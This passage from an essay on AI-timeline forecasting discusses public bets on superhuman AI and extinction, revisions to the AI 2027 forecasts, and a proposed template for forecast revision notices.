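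Within weeks of publishing AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues had confirmed two bets. Diego Basch gets $100 if there is no superhuman coder by the end of 2028, and pays $100 otherwise. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, risked $800 to win $100 by betting that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*. The team profits on average if its chance of winning that bet is above 100 ÷ 900, or 11%. One of Kokotajlo's colleagues complained in the announcement that they were "basically giving money away to Jan". The complaint was partly a joke, but taken literally it means that this colleague saw less than an 11% chance of AI 2027 proving at least as accurate as *What 2026 Looks Like*.

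These bets show what someone believed on one day in 2025. Since then Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone has moved to late 2029 and back to 2027, but the bet with Basch hasn't changed. The team also found that most of the bets people offered depended on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so winning ten of them would be little more impressive than winning one.

In a bet on human extinction, the optimist has to pay first, because the pessimist couldn't collect after winning. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface then.

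Accepting the bet shows very little about how likely Yudkowsky thinks extinction is, even though it seems worthwhile only if he puts the chance at 50% or more. He keeps $100 for certain and pays back $200 if humanity survives. As the economist Scott Sumner pointed out under Caplan's post, this is really a loan, and no loan has to be repaid if the world ends. Doubling $100 in thirteen years takes 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could borrow at 3%, he would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and he would still owe nothing if the world ended. The ordinary loan is therefore better for him however likely extinction is. Yudkowsky said at the time that the bet didn't represent a strong view. He had just lost two large bets, Caplan kept winning, and he hoped Caplan's luck would help humanity survive.

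Greg Colbourn, who wants AI development paused, made a much larger bet in 2024. Under the terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, the other side gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI, and Colbourn must pay €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. This is like borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation, when he could already borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%. Commenters suggested a loan instead, but he replied that loans might not be much cheaper over the whole period and that his main aim was to show how serious he was. He has also struggled to guarantee payment, having been told that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. He has since accepted a second bet, announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), on the same terms as Yudkowsky's, with $250 paid up front and $500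 due in 2030.

Doom bets show that someone will accept embarrassment and expense for a belief, but they measure the belief poorly. Bets on events that would come before a catastrophe work better, because the winner can collect and spend the money. Basch's is one example. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes another, in which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically enough by the end of 2044. Caplan himself judges whether it has, and readers have to wait eighteen years for the result.

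### Deciding in advance what would change your mind

In mid-2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post by a user called Valentine, suggested that if 2028 arrives and things feel "basically like" they did in 2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine expected that otherwise they would say timelines were a little longer than they had thought, but AGI was just around the corner. The proposal is similar to a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell shares if the price falls to a certain level, so that the owner can't find a reason to hold on.

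A condition for revising a forecast needs to be precise, and Valentine admitted to having no precise definition of "basically like it does today". The first person to reply also objected to the date, because most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 the most likely period and so already expected an uneventful 2028. Someone with a median of 2031, the reply added, would probably be more frightened in 2028 than in 2025.

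Kokotajlo said that he had honestly believed in AI 2027's short timeline and that he now gave even odds by the end of 2028, about a year later than he would have said a year before. Asked what had changed so soon after April, he explained that the draft was finished in December and the team had spent the following months editing. These were good answers, but he gave them in the comments under someone else's post, where most people who had read AI 2027 would never see them.

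A trigger for revising a forecast works better when it uses an event that one side thinks likely. Suppose a reader is undecided between two views. AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 under the first view and a 2% chance under the second. If it doesn't arrive, the odds between the views go from even to 0.60 to 0.98, and the reader's confidence in the first falls from 50% to 38%. That isn't enough to justify the reader's deciding to stop worrying. If instead the event is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, with a 75% chance under the first view and 10% under the second, a year without one cuts confidence in the first view from 50% to 22%.

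Graders can also set triggers for revising their verdicts. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay of the same name, states what evidence would reverse each verdict. This takes one sentence per verdict and makes it much harder for the grader to explain away later events.

### Does it help to name no date?

All the methods so far require a forecast, and some people refuse to give one. Yudkowsky has long told people to stop trading timelines. In December 2025 he also accused Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, of making bad estimates of timelines and the odds of ruin, basing its grants on them, and promoting them over saner views. His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median of 2050 for the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast.

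Yudkowsky argued in the discussion that it is better to say "I don't know" than to publish something wrong. One critic replied that he had implied dates all along, citing his bet with Caplan and a December 2022 post saying that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. That child would start kindergarten in about September 2028. The critic guessed that Cotra's forecast of 2050 corresponded to about 2056 for AI that could kill everyone. On that guess, Yudkowsky's implied date is closer than Cotra's only if such AI arrives before about 2042.

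This is a little unfair to him. The bet shows almost nothing about his odds, and the 2022 post was mainly a warning against hype after ChatGPT. Yudkowsky did commit to a direction, though, when he told Cotra that her timelines were too long, and so far this looks right. But 2027 and 2049 are both earlier than 2050, and a funder would plan very differently for each.

A published number, unlike "I don't know", also lets other people find out exactly what went wrong. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, which a reader quoted under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, found that Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computing power. Cotra's big error was estimating that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the rate was more like 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7, and 200% to a factor of 243.

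Yudkowsky has a stronger case about what the funder left unsaid. People who knew Open Philanthropy replied that many of its staff had expected transformative AI in less than thirty years, and that much of its AI safety money went to work that mattered most if AI came early. One participant remembered a private talk in 2018 where speakers close to the funder took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. Another had worked on Tom Davidson's model of a faster takeoff, which existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021 but came out in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT, following a year of checks and feedback. The checks were reasonable, but in the meantime outsiders had a median of 2050 to go on. A short note saying that many staff now expected AI sooner would have been more informative than another year of polishing.

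Refusing to name a date protects a forecaster from being scored, but readers can still hold them to whatever they did say. Someone who really doesn't know can give a wide range, or say which years would surprise them.

### A complete notice

A notice that makes up for the weaknesses of these methods would have six parts:

1. The old and new figures for the same milestone. The old figures should include the first one published, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.
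2. The reason for the change, and roughly how much each cause contributed.
3. The type of change: an update, a clarification, a correction or a retraction.
4. What evidence would reverse it.
5. What people who relied on the old figure should reconsider, and what they shouldn't.
6. A link to the notice at the top of the original publication.

The November 2026 post by Lifland and colleagues does well on several of these. Its opening gives the new forecast, the main reason for it and the assumption that nobody deliberately slows down. They also admit that their own model had given such evidence a very low probability, and they ask for corrections. But the only old figure in the opening is Kokotajlo's for a SAR, so the opening doesn't show how far Lifland's forecast or anyone's AGI date moved.

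The revision of November 2025 needed a notice more, since it caused most of the confusion. It could have read like this:

> As of 22 November 2025, we expect AGI later than we did when we published AI 2027 in April. By AGI we mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo's median has moved from 2028 to 2030, and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. We set the story in 2027 because we thought it the most likely year, but none of us gave AGI better than even odds by then. This is mostly an update, because progress has been somewhat slower than in the story and early results from our new model point to later dates. Part of Eli's change is a correction of errors in our April model. We'll probably move our dates earlier if the length of coding task that AI can complete doubles every four months or faster until next May, and later if doubling takes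 more than eight months. We suggest reconsidering any plan that only works if AGI arrives by the end of 2027. Preparing in case it does is still worthwhile, since Daniel gives that about a 20% chance.

The reversal conditions are invented, and the 20% comes from an account Lifland gave two months later. The rest was available at the time. The real front-page note said "somewhat longer", while this one gives four dates. A journalist who saw those dates in January could have worked out that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by two years and Lifland's by four.

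Writing the notice would also have exposed early that the forecasters hadn't settled whether their dates assume that nobody slows AI development. The notice doesn't say, because they didn't settle that until the following August. With the reversal condition, readers would have known by April 2026 to expect an earlier date from Kokotajlo, who had cut his estimate of the doubling time to four months. They would have been less sure about Lifland, who had cut his to four and a half.

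### Is this worth the trouble?

A public revision need not take much time away from forecasting. The model notice is about 200 words long, and most of it consists of numbers the forecasters already had. Revisions can be shorter still. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, one reader placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. They later added that this wasn't accurate, because more careful thought had moved them towards slightly longer timelines, close to Lifland's. They also said their views weren't very stable. That took five sentences and covered the old view, the new one and the type of change. Small changes can wait for the next regular update.

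Forecasters can also game a notice by choosing a reversal condition that will never be met, calling a correction an update, or comparing the new date only with the last one. The August 2026 update began by saying that timelines "haven't changed much", which was roughly true since April, but Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was by then about two years earlier than in January. Giving the first figure as well as the latest makes such drift visible. The best protection against the other tricks is probably to let a critic choose the reversal condition or the questions to grade before anyone knows the answers. A forecaster who wants to mislead people still can, but only by putting a specific claim in writing, where someone like titotal can find it.

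The hardest objection is that these rules reward vagueness, because a forecaster who only says "soon" never has to correct the dates that others must keep revising. Readers and journalists can reduce this advantage by treating people who give no dates or odds as having no record, instead of a clean one. They can also ask for a range. Someone who calls AGI imminent, or dismisses it as decades away, should be able to say what they expect to see by the end of 2028, and an interviewer can write down the answer.
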